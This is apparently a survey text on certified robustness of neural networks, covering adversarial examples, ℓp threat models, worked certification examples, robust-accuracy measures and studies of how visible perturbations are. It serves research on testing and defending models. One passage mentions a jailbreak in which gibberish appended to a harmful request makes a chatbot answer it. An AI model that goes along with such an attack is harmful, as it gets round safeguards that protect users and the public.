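# Certified robustness of neural networks: attacks, certified defenses and robustness quantification

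## Adversarial examples and the three research problems

Certified robustness is the branch of machine learning that tries to prove that small changes to an input cannot alter a neural network's prediction. Researchers want such proofs because of a weakness that two groups described in 2013. Someone who knows the inner workings of an image classifier can often make it misclassify a photograph by changing the photograph too slightly for a person to notice. An input changed slightly and deliberately so that the network misclassifies it is called an adversarial example. This weakness led to three research problems: finding adversarial examples (attacks), building networks that resist them (defenses), and measuring how large a change a network withstands (robustness quantification). All three concern the same quantity, the distance from an input to the nearest input that the network classifies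 differently.

A classifier takes an input x, such as an image represented as a list of pixel brightnesses, and computes a score for every class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. The margin is that score minus the highest score of any other class, so a network that gives a picture 7.1 for "whale", 5.6 for "turtle" and less for everything else predicts "whale" with a margin of 1.5. The prediction can change only where the margin shrinks to zero, and the inputs where this happens form the decision boundary. A large margin does not guarantee that the boundary is far away, because the scores may change quickly as the input moves. The margin can be read directly from the network's output, but the distance to the boundary is harder to find, and much of the mathematics of the subject is about deriving that distance from the margin.

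### The discovery

Evasion attacks are older than deep learning. According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, the first systematic ones targeted linear classifiers, with spam filtering as the running example, and the idea then spread that nonlinear classifiers might be harder to evade. In 2013 Biggio, Corona and colleagues tested this idea in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*. They trained support vector machines (an older type of classifier) and small neural networks to separate malicious PDF files from harmless ones by how often each keyword occurs in a file. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but can hardly remove any without corrupting the file. Within that restriction, the attack used gradient descent to repeatedly change the keyword counts in the direction that lowered the "malicious" score fastest, up to a maximum total change. Adding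 five to ten keywords was enough to get almost any malicious file past a linear support vector machine.

The neural networks looked much harder to evade, but this was misleading. Their scores were almost flat far from the decision boundary, so the descent stalled at the start. Evasion succeeded more often when the researchers added a term that pulled each file toward known harmless files.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same fragility in image recognition and named adversarial examples. For an image x and a chosen wrong class, they looked for the change r of smallest Euclidean length that makes the network assign x + r to that class while keeping every pixel within its permitted range. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard numerical optimizer. For every network and image they tried, they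 found an image nearly indistinguishable from the original that the network misclassified.

Some of their measurements used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel brightness from 0 to 1. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (as a root mean square) reduced one small network's accuracy to 0 percent, while random noise nearly twice as large, at 0.1, caused no errors. The network tolerated changes in most directions but failed in a few that random testing rarely finds. Other networks also misclassified many of the adversarial examples. When the researchers enlarged the changes to 0.1, a second network trained on an entirely different set of digits misclassified 43 percent of the examples, compared with under 3 percent for random noise of the same size. The errors are therefore not due only to chance in a single training run.

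### The threat model and the minimum adversarial distortion

Any claim about how fragile a network is has to specify which changes to its input count. A threat model specifies these changes and what the attacker knows about the network. Li, Xie and Li (2020) note in *SoK*, a systematic review of certified robustness, that most work on certificates assumes an attacker who knows the whole network, including every weight. A guarantee that holds against such an attacker also holds against one who knows less.

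For the permitted changes, the standard choice is an ℓp ball of radius ε, meaning all inputs within distance ε of the original. The distance is the ℓp norm of the change δ:

‖δ‖p = (|δ1|^p + … + |δn|^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the norm is the sum of the sizes of the changes. With p = 2, it is the Euclidean length. As p goes to infinity, it becomes the largest single change, so an ℓ∞ ball limits the change to each pixel separately. The change δ = (0.3, −0.4) has length 0.7 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 0.4 in ℓ∞. For a network with two inputs, the corresponding balls are a diamond, a disc and a square. Which norm makes sense depends on the application. Biggio and colleagues used ℓ1 for PDF files, where it equals the number of added keywords.

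*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) defines the minimum adversarial distortion of an input x, written r* here, as the smallest ℓp distance from x at which an adversarial example exists. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) calls this quantity the robustness of the classifier at x. It depends on the network, the input and the norm, but it does not indicate whether the prediction is correct. If the network misclassifies x, a large r* means only that the error is stable.

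Many methods instead check whether the ball of a given radius ε contains any adversarial example. Li and colleagues phrase this as minimizing, for each rival class, the correct class's score minus the rival's over the whole ball. If all of these minima are positive, no input in the ball changes the prediction, and r* is larger than ε. A check that is always correct can also be used to locate r* by bisection, as Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) describe in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*. Bisection starts with an interval that must contain r*, tests its midpoint, keeps the half that can still contain r*, and repeats.

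### Bounds from above and from below

A successful attack gives an upper bound on r*. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.8, the nearest one is at most that far away. How tight the bound is depends on the attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested two attacks on GoogLeNet, an image recognition network. The changes from an earlier one-step attack averaged 4.7 percent of the length of the image vector, while those from their own method averaged 0.19 percent, about 25 times less. Weng and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, object to the custom of treating attack results as a measure of robustness, since the results reflect the attack as much as the network. A failed attack establishes nothing, as the stalled descent on the PDF classifiers illustrates.

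A certificate proves that no change within a stated radius alters the prediction, so the radius is a lower bound on r*. The proof covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet. Szegedy and colleagues anticipated the idea when they observed that if no layer of a network amplifies changes much, adversarial examples cannot appear nearby. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) then gave the first formal guarantees tailored to individual inputs in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. A radius of 0 is always valid but useless, so in *Towards Fast Computation*, Weng and colleagues ask that the radius be reasonably close to r* and that the computation finish in reasonable time. These demands conflict because computing r* exactly is intractable for all but small networks.

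An estimate is meant to approximate r*, or a lower bound on it, but is not guaranteed to be at most r*. One example is the CLEVER score, which Weng and colleagues compute from sampled gradients.

A defense tries to increase r*. Empirical defenses make known attacks fail more often but give no guarantee against others. A certified defense builds or trains a network so that certificates with useful radii are feasible to compute. A fair test of any defense must also measure accuracy, because a network that puts every input in the same class has no adversarial examples.

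Certification belongs to two of these areas. A certificate is a measurement that one can compute even for a network that wasn't designed to be robust, while a certified defense is a network built to score well on that measurement. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on robust network design, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) separate these roles by considering whether each method makes a network more robust and whether it certifies that robustness. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, makes networks more robust but doesn't certify them. Formal verification certifies a network without changing it. Limiting a network's Lipschitz constant (the largest factor by which a function can amplify a change in its input) does both. Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, also does both, but its certificates hold only with high probability.

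Brau and colleagues add that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. Aggressive data augmentation may produce a network that is hard to fool but has no available proof of robustness. A linear classifier can always be certified, but the certified radius may be tiny. A certified defense can therefore raise the certified radius in two ways, by pushing the decision boundary away from the data or by making the network easier to verify, so that the certified radius is closer to the actual distance to the boundary. The second effect matters a good deal in practice. Li and colleagues report that most approximate verification methods cannot certify high robustness for networks with empirical defenses, even though exact methods have shown that some small networks of this type are highly robust.

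### The linear case

For a linear classifier the upper and lower bounds meet. Take two classes and a score w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights and b a constant, and let the sign of the score determine the class. A change δ shifts the score by w·δ, and to reach the boundary the shift has to cancel w·x + b. So the problem is to find how large a shift a change of a given length can produce. The answer is the dual norm of w, which *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines as the largest value of |w·δ| over all δ of length at most 1. Hence

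r* = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the result as a normalized margin. The proof uses Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖q ‖δ‖p. This inequality is the certificate because it rules out any shorter change that reaches the boundary. The optimal attack is the δ that makes the two sides equal.

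Let w = (3, −4), b = 1 and x = (2, 1). The score is 3·2 − 4·1 + 1 = 3. In ℓ2 the dual norm is √(9 + 16) = 5, so r* = 3/5, and the nearest boundary point is (1.64, 1.48). In ℓ∞ the dual norm is 3 + 4 = 7, so r* = 3/7 ≈ 0.43. The attacker lowers the first coordinate by 3/7 and raises the second by 3/7, reaching about (1.57, 1.43). The ℓ∞ distance is smaller because an ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker change every coordinate by the full amount at once.

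The difference is much larger with many inputs. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, as in MNIST, every weight has size 0.1, and the score is again 3. In ℓ2 the dual norm is 2.8 and r* is about 1.07. In ℓ∞ the dual norm is 78.4 and r* is about 0.038, so changing each pixel by less than 4 percent of the brightness range is enough. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that linear classifiers also have adversarial examples, which people had often seen as a flaw of deep networks in particular. Measurements by Szegedy and colleagues support this. On MNIST the average change they needed was 0.062 for a linear classifier, and 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with hidden layers.

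When there are more than two classes, the same formula applies to each rival class. The distance is the difference between the two scores divided by the dual norm of the difference between the two weight vectors. The smallest of these distances is r*.

### An example network with an exact answer

Hidden layers bend the decision boundary, and a single linear formula no longer covers the whole input space. A network with two inputs is enough to show what changes. Let it have a hidden layer of two ReLU units, each of which outputs max(z, 0), so that a positive input z passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. One unit receives x1 + x2 and the other receives x1 − x2. The network gives class A the constant score 1 and gives class B the sum of the two units' outputs. The score of A minus the score of B is

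m(x) = 1 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

The prediction is A where m is positive and B where m is negative. At the origin, x = (0, 0), both units output 0, so m = 1 and the prediction is A.

Each unit is either on or off, and m is linear for any fixed pattern of on and off units. The formula for the linear case therefore gives the answer for each pattern separately.

| x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | m(x) | ℓ∞ distance from the origin to m = 0 |
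|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 1 − 2·x1 | 0.5 |
| positive | negative | 1 − x1 − x2 | 0.5 |
| negative | positive | 1 − x1 + x2 | 0.5 |
| negative | negative | 1 | m never reaches 0 |

The exact ℓ∞ distance at the origin is 0.5. If neither coordinate moves by more than ε, the two outputs together never exceed 2ε, so m is at least 1 − 2ε, which is positive for every ε below 0.5. At (0.5, 0) the two classes tie, and any larger radius includes inputs of class B. The ℓ2 distance is also 0.5, because (0.5, 0) is the closest boundary point to the origin in that norm too.

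Any method applied to the network can be judged against this known value. An attack that ends at (0.6, 0.2), where m = −0.2, gives an upper bound of 0.6. A proof that covers a radius of 0.25 is correct but certifies only half of the true distance. Checking every pattern is easy with two units, but n units can have up to 2^n patterns, which is too many to enumerate for a network of realistic size.

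### From single inputs to accuracy

Papers often fix a radius ε and count the robust inputs instead of reporting a distance for each input. The true robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have no adversarial example within ε. This share is usually too hard to compute, so researchers report two substitutes. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. It is too high if the attacks fail on an input that does have an adversarial example within ε. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a certificate of radius ε exists. It is too low if a correctly classified input is robust at ε but has no certificate.

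Suppose a network classifies 95 of 100 test images correctly. Attacks within radius ε succeed on 35 of the 95, so the empirical robust accuracy is 60 percent. A verifier certifies 40 images, so the certified accuracy is 40 percent. The true robust accuracy on these images lies between 40 and 60 percent, because the verifier could not certify 20 of the images that withstood the attacks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both measures alongside ordinary accuracy, using the AutoAttack suite to measure empirical robust accuracy.

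The interval can be very wide. For one document classifier in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026), certified accuracy is 0 percent and accuracy under attack is about 50 percent, so a network with zero certified accuracy may still be fairly robust. A certified accuracy close to ordinary accuracy is not always a good sign either. Two networks in the same paper collapsed into constant classifiers after fine-tuning, and their certified accuracy equals their ordinary accuracy because they put every document in the same class.

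Authors also use terms differently. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses "empirical robust accuracy" for the share of inputs that a verifier certifies, which is a lower bound on robust accuracy, although the phrase usually refers to an upper bound.

### Other ways to divide the field

The division into attacks, defenses and robustness quantification is one of several. *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018), a paper on certifying convolutional networks, divides only evaluation methods. It separates game-based approaches, which test a network against a chosen set of attacks, from verification-based approaches, which prove a bound for all attacks under a threat model. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) makes nearly the same split for robustness studies in general, calling the two groups attack-based and verification-based.

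Li and colleagues start by dividing defenses into empirical and certifiable ones. They also distinguish methods that evaluate robustness (attacks and verification) from methods that improve it (empirical defenses and robust training), so certified methods fall into both groups. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) has a wider scope, with verification, testing, attack and defence, and interpretability as its headings.

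Weng and colleagues use the term "robustness quantification", though not entirely consistently. *Evaluating robustness of neural networks*, Weng's 2020 doctoral thesis at MIT, applies it both to the CLEVER score and to algorithms that produce certificates. The abstract of *POPQORN*, which Weng co-wrote, equates quantification with certified lower bounds, but the paper's comparison of quantification methods includes CLEVER and marks it as uncertified. When the term covers both, a quantified robustness of 0.3 may be a guarantee or an estimate, depending on the method used to compute it.

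## Why the perturbation must be small and hard to see

The minimum adversarial distortion is worth measuring only if it is limited to changes that a classifier should ignore. Swapping a photograph of a cat for one of a dog changes the classifier's answer, but the new answer is correct. Researchers therefore limit the perturbation δ, the change an attacker makes to the input. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (Silva and Najafirad, 2020) calls a small perturbation the "fundamental premise" of adversarial attacks. The limit is meant to keep the correct label the same, help the attack escape human notice, and define the exact set of inputs that a proof must cover. An ℓp ball defines that set, but it is only a proxy for whether the correct label stays the same and whether a person would notice the change.

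### What the limit is for

If a perturbation changes what an image shows, a new prediction is not an error. It is hard to decide whether the perturbation has done so, because a digitally altered image is usually no longer a photograph of any real scene. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) assume that their perturbations are too small to change the true class, so they take the label that people gave the original image as correct for the altered one. Robustness benchmarks rely on the same assumption when they score a perturbed test image against its original label.

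Escaping notice is a different requirement from preserving the correct label, since a large sticker on a stop sign is obvious but doesn't change what the sign is. A person who recognizes an attack can often stop it by ordinary means. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, give the example of someone caught wearing a disguise at an airport. Elsayed and colleagues stress, however, that the definition of an adversarial example does not require it to be imperceptible.

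The threat model must set an exact limit on the perturbation, regardless of what people can see, because a proof has to cover every permitted input. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier editions of this contest between verification programs accepted counterexamples that exceeded the stated limits by a tiny tolerance. One program could then prove a property while another produced a counterexample to it, and both answers could count as correct. The 2026 edition allows no tolerance on the input.

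This can happen with the example network. Its exact ℓ∞ distance at the origin is 0.5, so robustness can be proved for ε = 0.49995. With a tolerance of 0.0001, a program could still submit (0.50005, 0), which the network puts in class B.

### The usual budgets

Image files usually store each brightness value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale these values to the range from 0 to 1, so they write ε, the attacker's budget, as a fraction with denominator 255. The usual ℓ∞ budgets for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 color photographs in ten classes, are 2/255 and 8/255. For TinyImageNet, which has 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes, research on certified defenses usually uses 1/255. A budget of 8/255 lets each value move by about 3 percent of the full range, while 1/255 is the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record.

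These numbers look tiny, but they apply to every value at once. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 values in all. If an attacker changes all of them by 8/255, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation is

√3072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.43 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74.

Turning one pixel from black to white changes three values by 1 each, which gives an ℓ2 length of √3 ≈ 1.73. Faint noise over the whole picture therefore has almost the same ℓ2 length as one obvious pixel change, but only the noise fits within the ℓ∞ budget. The same formula gives 0.43 for both CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and TinyImageNet at 1/255, because a TinyImageNet image has four times as many values.

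The preference for ℓ∞ originated in the argument that digital cameras and files discard changes smaller than their rounding precision. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls this a reasonable but arbitrary choice, since people also react to how many pixels change. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, offers another argument for ℓ∞. The MNIST handwritten digits include a 7 and a 9 that are only 3.21 apart in ℓ2. Noise that changes each of the 784 pixels by 0.3 has an ℓ2 length of 8.4, so a noisy 7 can be farther from the clean 7 than a 9 is. In ℓ∞, the noisy 7 is closer, at a distance of 0.3, while the 9 is 0.996 away.

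The effect of a given budget depends on the network. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) trained the same type of CIFAR-10 network with and without adversarial training and ran the AutoAttack suite at several budgets.

| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.7% | 39.2% | 6.5% | 0.04% | 0% |
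| Adversarial | 74.4% | 68.3% | 62.1% | 49.6% | 28.4% |

A budget of 2/255 defeats the ordinary network almost completely, so 8/255 is mainly a test for defended networks. On 224 × 224 pixel photographs of birds, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 73.7 percent to 0.15 percent at 1/255. Larger images give the attacker more values to change, although telling 200 bird species apart is also a harder task.

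### Harmless changes outside the ball

ℓp distance does not match human perception, since a slight rotation or shift can look harmless yet move an image far outside a small ℓp ball. Sharif and colleagues measured two such changes to 32 × 32 photographs, one of a dog and one of a horse. The altered pictures looked much like the originals, but they were at least 15.83 away in ℓ2 and at least 0.87 in ℓ∞, about 9 and 28 times what the 8/255 budget allows.

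ℓp norms compare images pixel by pixel, so two images that look alike can be far apart. If a checkerboard with squares one pixel wide moves sideways by one pixel, black and white swap everywhere. Every value changes by 1 and the distance is the largest possible, although the pattern looks the same. Photographs are smoother, but a small camera movement has the same effect along every sharp edge. Similarly, adding 20/255 to every value makes a picture only slightly brighter, yet the change is two and a half times the 8/255 budget.

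An image's color and texture can change a great deal without looking wrong. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) tested one attack that recolors images and another that alters their texture. 598 online workers saw pairs of original and attacked images for three seconds and picked the more realistic one. They picked the attacked image 47.6 percent of the time for one attack and 43.3 percent for the other, while random guessing would give 50 percent. The test measured whether an image looks real, a weaker condition than looking identical to the original.

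According to *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), networks hardened against ℓ∞ perturbations remain vulnerable to small rotations and shifts. The Shadow Attack uses large but natural-looking changes to make certified networks fail.

### Small changes that alter the label

The opposite failure is a bigger problem for certification because it concerns the inputs that a certificate covers. Sharif and colleagues tested it with 399 people. One group classified unaltered images, another ordinary adversarial examples, and a third images altered to mislead people as well as networks. The two sets of altered images were about equally far from the originals.

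| Limit on the change | Unaltered | Ordinary attack | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4 to 5 percent of pixels (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2 distance of 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages show how often people answered correctly. The MNIST result is the most striking, since editing a few dozen pixels by hand is enough to turn one digit into another. But the CIFAR-10 limits are more than three times the usual ones today. The ℓ∞ limit is 0.1, or about 25/255, versus the usual 8/255, and the ℓ2 limit is 6 versus 1.74. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that fooling people might be impossible under smaller limits.

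A certificate can make this problem worse. Suppose the correct label in the example network's task changes from A to B when x1 reaches 0.4. The network predicts A throughout the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.45 around the origin, so a certificate for that radius is valid. It therefore guarantees that the network predicts A at (0.42, 0), where the correct label is B.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, produced such cases with real networks. They made small perturbations that changed an image's class according to human labelers but provably left certified networks' predictions unchanged. They call these inputs invariance-based adversarial examples because the network's prediction stays the same when it should change. They also found that defenses against ordinary adversarial examples reduce accuracy on invariance-based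 ones.

The formal guarantee behind certified accuracy therefore needs assumptions about the correct labels. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound on expected accuracy under any attack of size ε if two conditions hold. Inputs with different correct labels must lie at least 2ε apart, and the correct label must stay constant within distance ε of every input.

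Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested whether CIFAR-10 images keep their labels when perturbed within the standard budget of 8/255. Their best network classified 73.71 percent of the 10,000 test images correctly under AutoAttack, a record at the time. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then classified the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39 percent of these, most of the human raters saw the same wrong class as the network. The rest of the invalid images showed no clear object.

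If people would classify all the remaining 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy under attack would be 90.46 percent. This number resembles a limit that Bartoldson and colleagues had derived by other means. They trained many networks and fitted formulas for how the loss (a measure of error) depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training images D. For synthetic training images of perfect quality, one formula is

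L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

The first two terms shrink to zero as the network and the data grow, but E remains and limits accuracy to about 90 percent. Even reaching human performance with the methods of 2024 would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors.

Together, the two results suggest that part of the remaining error comes from images with no correct answer. The size of that part is uncertain because all three raters belonged to the research team and the 90.46 percent depends on the assumption about the other 7,371 images. The raters also made mistakes without any attack. They were right on about 64 percent of the 2,629 attacked images, 25 percent lower than their accuracy on the originals, so they must have misread more than a tenth of the originals. With the invalid images removed, the network's accuracy under attack rises from 73.71 to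 79.49 percent, so the network still makes many errors on images that people can read.

Attacks on robust networks may be especially likely to produce invalid images. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which perturbations misled people more easily when computed against a robust network. This may be because such a network changes its answer only when the picture starts to resemble something else.

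Perturbations can influence people even when a careful viewer would still give the image the same label. Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people images for about 65 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. They had computed the perturbations to fool ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitates the blurring of the human eye. The ℓ∞ budget was 32/255, which is large enough to notice on the screen.

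Two control conditions helped rule out simpler explanations. One turned the same perturbation upside down, which degrades the image equally but should remove the perturbation's specific effect. In the other, neither available answer was correct, and the researchers checked whether the perturbation pushed people toward a particular wrong one. They concluded that adversarial examples that transfer well between networks also influence people who have little time. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that subtler changes also affect people.

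### How well people notice perturbations

Noticing a perturbation is different from changing one's answer because of it. Redgrave and Czajka asked 330 people to mark images as perturbed or unperturbed. Each person saw ten bird photographs in five versions, one clean and the others perturbed at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People did poorly at the two lowest budgets, but spotted most perturbations at 4/255 and over 80 percent at 8/255. By this measure, the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is too visible for a stealthy attack, at least on larger pictures.

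Other recent experiments found much lower rates. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared original and perturbed photographs of faces side by side. They performed at chance level at 4/255 and identified the perturbed image 60.8 percent of the time at 8/255. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) describes a test with 50 images, half of them perturbed. Participants flagged 42 percent of the perturbed images at 16/255 and 27.4 percent at 8/255.

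The study designs explain some of the gap. Redgrave and Czajka showed their participants examples beforehand and then several versions of each bird, which makes differences easier to see. The pattern of the perturbation also matters. In a second experiment in the 2026 paper, ten people looked at images from four attacks, all at 16/255. They flagged 84 percent of the images from the most visible attack, 54 percent from the next, and about 30 percent from each of the other two. The researchers had told them that exactly half of the images were perturbed, although all were, so the average had to be near 50 percent. The percentages therefore show which attacks were easier to see, but not how often people would detect them in ordinary use.

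*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) criticizes certified robustness but accepts the size of the certified ball as a reliable proxy for how detectable an attack is. These experiments support that only loosely. For a fixed attack, a larger ε is easier to see, but the same ε can be conspicuous with one attack and hard to spot with another. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several distance measures with the point at which people first notice a difference between two images, and none matched it. The ℓ3 norm, which is rarely used, came closest but still varied widely between images.

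### Do attackers need to hide?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object to the requirement that the perturbation be small and hard to see. They looked for real products and services where an attacker would have to make an undetectable change to a given input, and found no compelling case. They classify attackers from the most restricted to the least.

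| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| An undetectable change to a given input | None found |
| Any change that preserves the content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match that evades a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks normal | An advertisement that secretly gives commands to a voice assistant |
| Any input with a required content or function | Spam, malware |
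| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Viewers of the illegal stream tolerate cropping or a strange border because they want the attack to succeed. Spammers compose their images from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. Attacks on road signs, which papers on defenses often cite as motivation, do not have to be subtle either. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it over without knowing any machine learning.

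An adversarial patch changes a small region of an image as strongly as the attacker likes, so its ℓ∞ size can be close to 1. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning detected 94.5 percent of patches from a standard method and 4.2 percent of patches designed to be invisible. An attacker can therefore hide a patch, but a conspicuous one can still fool the network.

Language models are an even clearer case. Mangal and colleagues reproduce an attack in which a user adds a string of gibberish to a harmful request and the chatbot then answers the request. The user is the attacker, and no one else is in the conversation to hide the string from.

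The objection has limits. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a less visible attack is often more useful, because the attacker can deny it more easily or continue it for longer. Visible changes would also defeat the purpose of some newer uses. The 2025 face study tested a method that adds noise to portraits so that image generators cannot learn a person's face from a few photographs. People who use it are attacking the image generator to protect themselves, and they want their pictures to look unchanged.

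### The defense of ℓp research

Mangal and colleagues answer that ℓp robustness is a minimum requirement for using a network where security matters. They concede that the threat model is too weak, because real attackers do not stay inside an ℓp ball, and also too strong, because few attackers can control every pixel. But they argue that a network that fails even this test has learned to rely on meaningless features.

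Redgrave and Czajka's results fit the argument, since a change of one brightness step per value reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 92 to 39 percent. But meeting the requirement can lower accuracy on unaltered images. Adversarial training lowered it by 17 percentage points in Redgrave and Czajka's experiment, and Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone would want a stop sign classifier that resists tiny perturbations but makes more mistakes on unaltered signs. The much larger network of Bartoldson and colleagues reached 93.68 percent on unaltered images, so the loss depends heavily on network size and the amount of training data.

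Mangal and colleagues also call ℓp robustness the "bedrock" for robustness to other changes, partly because the mathematics carries over. The rotations of an image do not form an ℓp ball, but the permitted angles form an interval, which is a ball in one dimension, so researchers can adapt ℓp methods to it. This claim holds up well. They also cite findings that training for ℓp robustness improves robustness to other changes. That may happen, but ℓ∞-hardened networks fail on small rotations, so nobody can rely on the improvement. Cullen and colleagues likewise warn that ordinary ℓp threat models are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts.

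Their remaining argument is that no one can write down a formal definition of "means the same to a person". A second neural network could test whether two images are similar, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, and a proof that relies on the second would then be unsound. This is a good reason to prove theorems about ℓp balls, but it does not answer Gilmer and colleagues' complaint that attackers have no reason to stay inside them. That complaint applies to papers that present ℓp robustness as security for a particular product. It has less force where ε describes sensor noise or serves as a basic test of stability, and Gilmer and colleagues explicitly exempt work with such aims.

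### Other ways to define the permitted changes

One alternative is to replace the ℓp norm with a measure closer to human vision. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares patterns in small regions of two images and gives 1 for identical pictures. Sharif and colleagues found that, like ℓp norms, it can rate different images as similar and similar images as different. It gave 0.89 for pictures of two different animals, 0.77 for a picture and its noisy copy, and only 0.36 for the slightly rotated horse. *DASH* (2025) describes other methods that measure color differences on a scale designed for human vision or restrict changes to fine detail that people barely see.

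LPIPS measures the distance between two images by comparing a trained network's internal responses to them. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that this distance correlates well with how often people detect several kinds of attack. But the 2019 study of just-noticeable differences found that distances based on a network's internal responses do not match human judgments. Both results can be true, because a distance may rank attacks correctly on average without giving a threshold that works for each image. For certification, LPIPS has the weakness that Mangal and colleagues describe, because a neural network defines the set of permitted inputs.

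Researchers can also ask people whether they can see a perturbation. *SCOOTER* (2025) provides a standard procedure for doing this with attacks that have no norm limit, based on more than 30,000 ratings. Its first results suggest that attacks that often fool networks are not the ones people find hardest to see. Researchers can use human ratings to evaluate existing attacks, but not to define the set of perturbations that a proof covers.

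Semantic transformations such as rotation, shifting and brightening can define a perturbation set, because a few numbers describe each of them. The example network shows how such a set differs from a ball. At the input (0, 0.6) the margin is 0.4. A clockwise rotation about the origin by an angle θ moves this point to (0.6 sin θ, 0.6 cos θ), and the margin falls to about 0.15 at 45°. Beyond 45° both units are on, so the margin is 1 − 1.2 sin θ, which reaches zero at about 56°. Counterclockwise rotations of the same size do not lower the margin, so the prediction withstands every rotation of less than 56°.

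The nearest boundary point in ℓ2 is (0.2, 0.8), at a distance of 0.28. A ball of that radius contains the rotated points only up to about 27°, so even a perfect ℓ2 certificate would cover less than half of the rotations that the network withstands. A certificate for the interval of angles could cover all of them, but it would not guarantee robustness to noise.

Text needs a different kind of set because words cannot be changed by small numerical amounts. Mangal and colleagues mention attacks that change whether a classifier labels a review positive by replacing words with synonyms. The corresponding set contains every sentence that can be formed by keeping each word or replacing it with an approved substitute. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five substitutes, the set has 6^20 members, or about 3.7 million billion, which is too many to check one at a time.

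Edit distance counts the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into another. It is more general and needs no list of synonyms. Like pixel distances, it can be a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Replacing "film" with "movie" takes five edits and doesn't change a review's meaning, while a single edit turns "the drug is now safe" into "the drug is not safe".

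## Attacks, and defenses trained on attacks

Researchers set up the search for an adversarial example in two ways. One fixes a radius ε and looks for the perturbation δ that raises the network's loss L the most:

maximize L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖p ≤ ε.

Here y is the correct label, and the loss is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The other sets no radius and looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction:

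minimize ‖δ‖p over all δ for which x and x + δ receive different classes.

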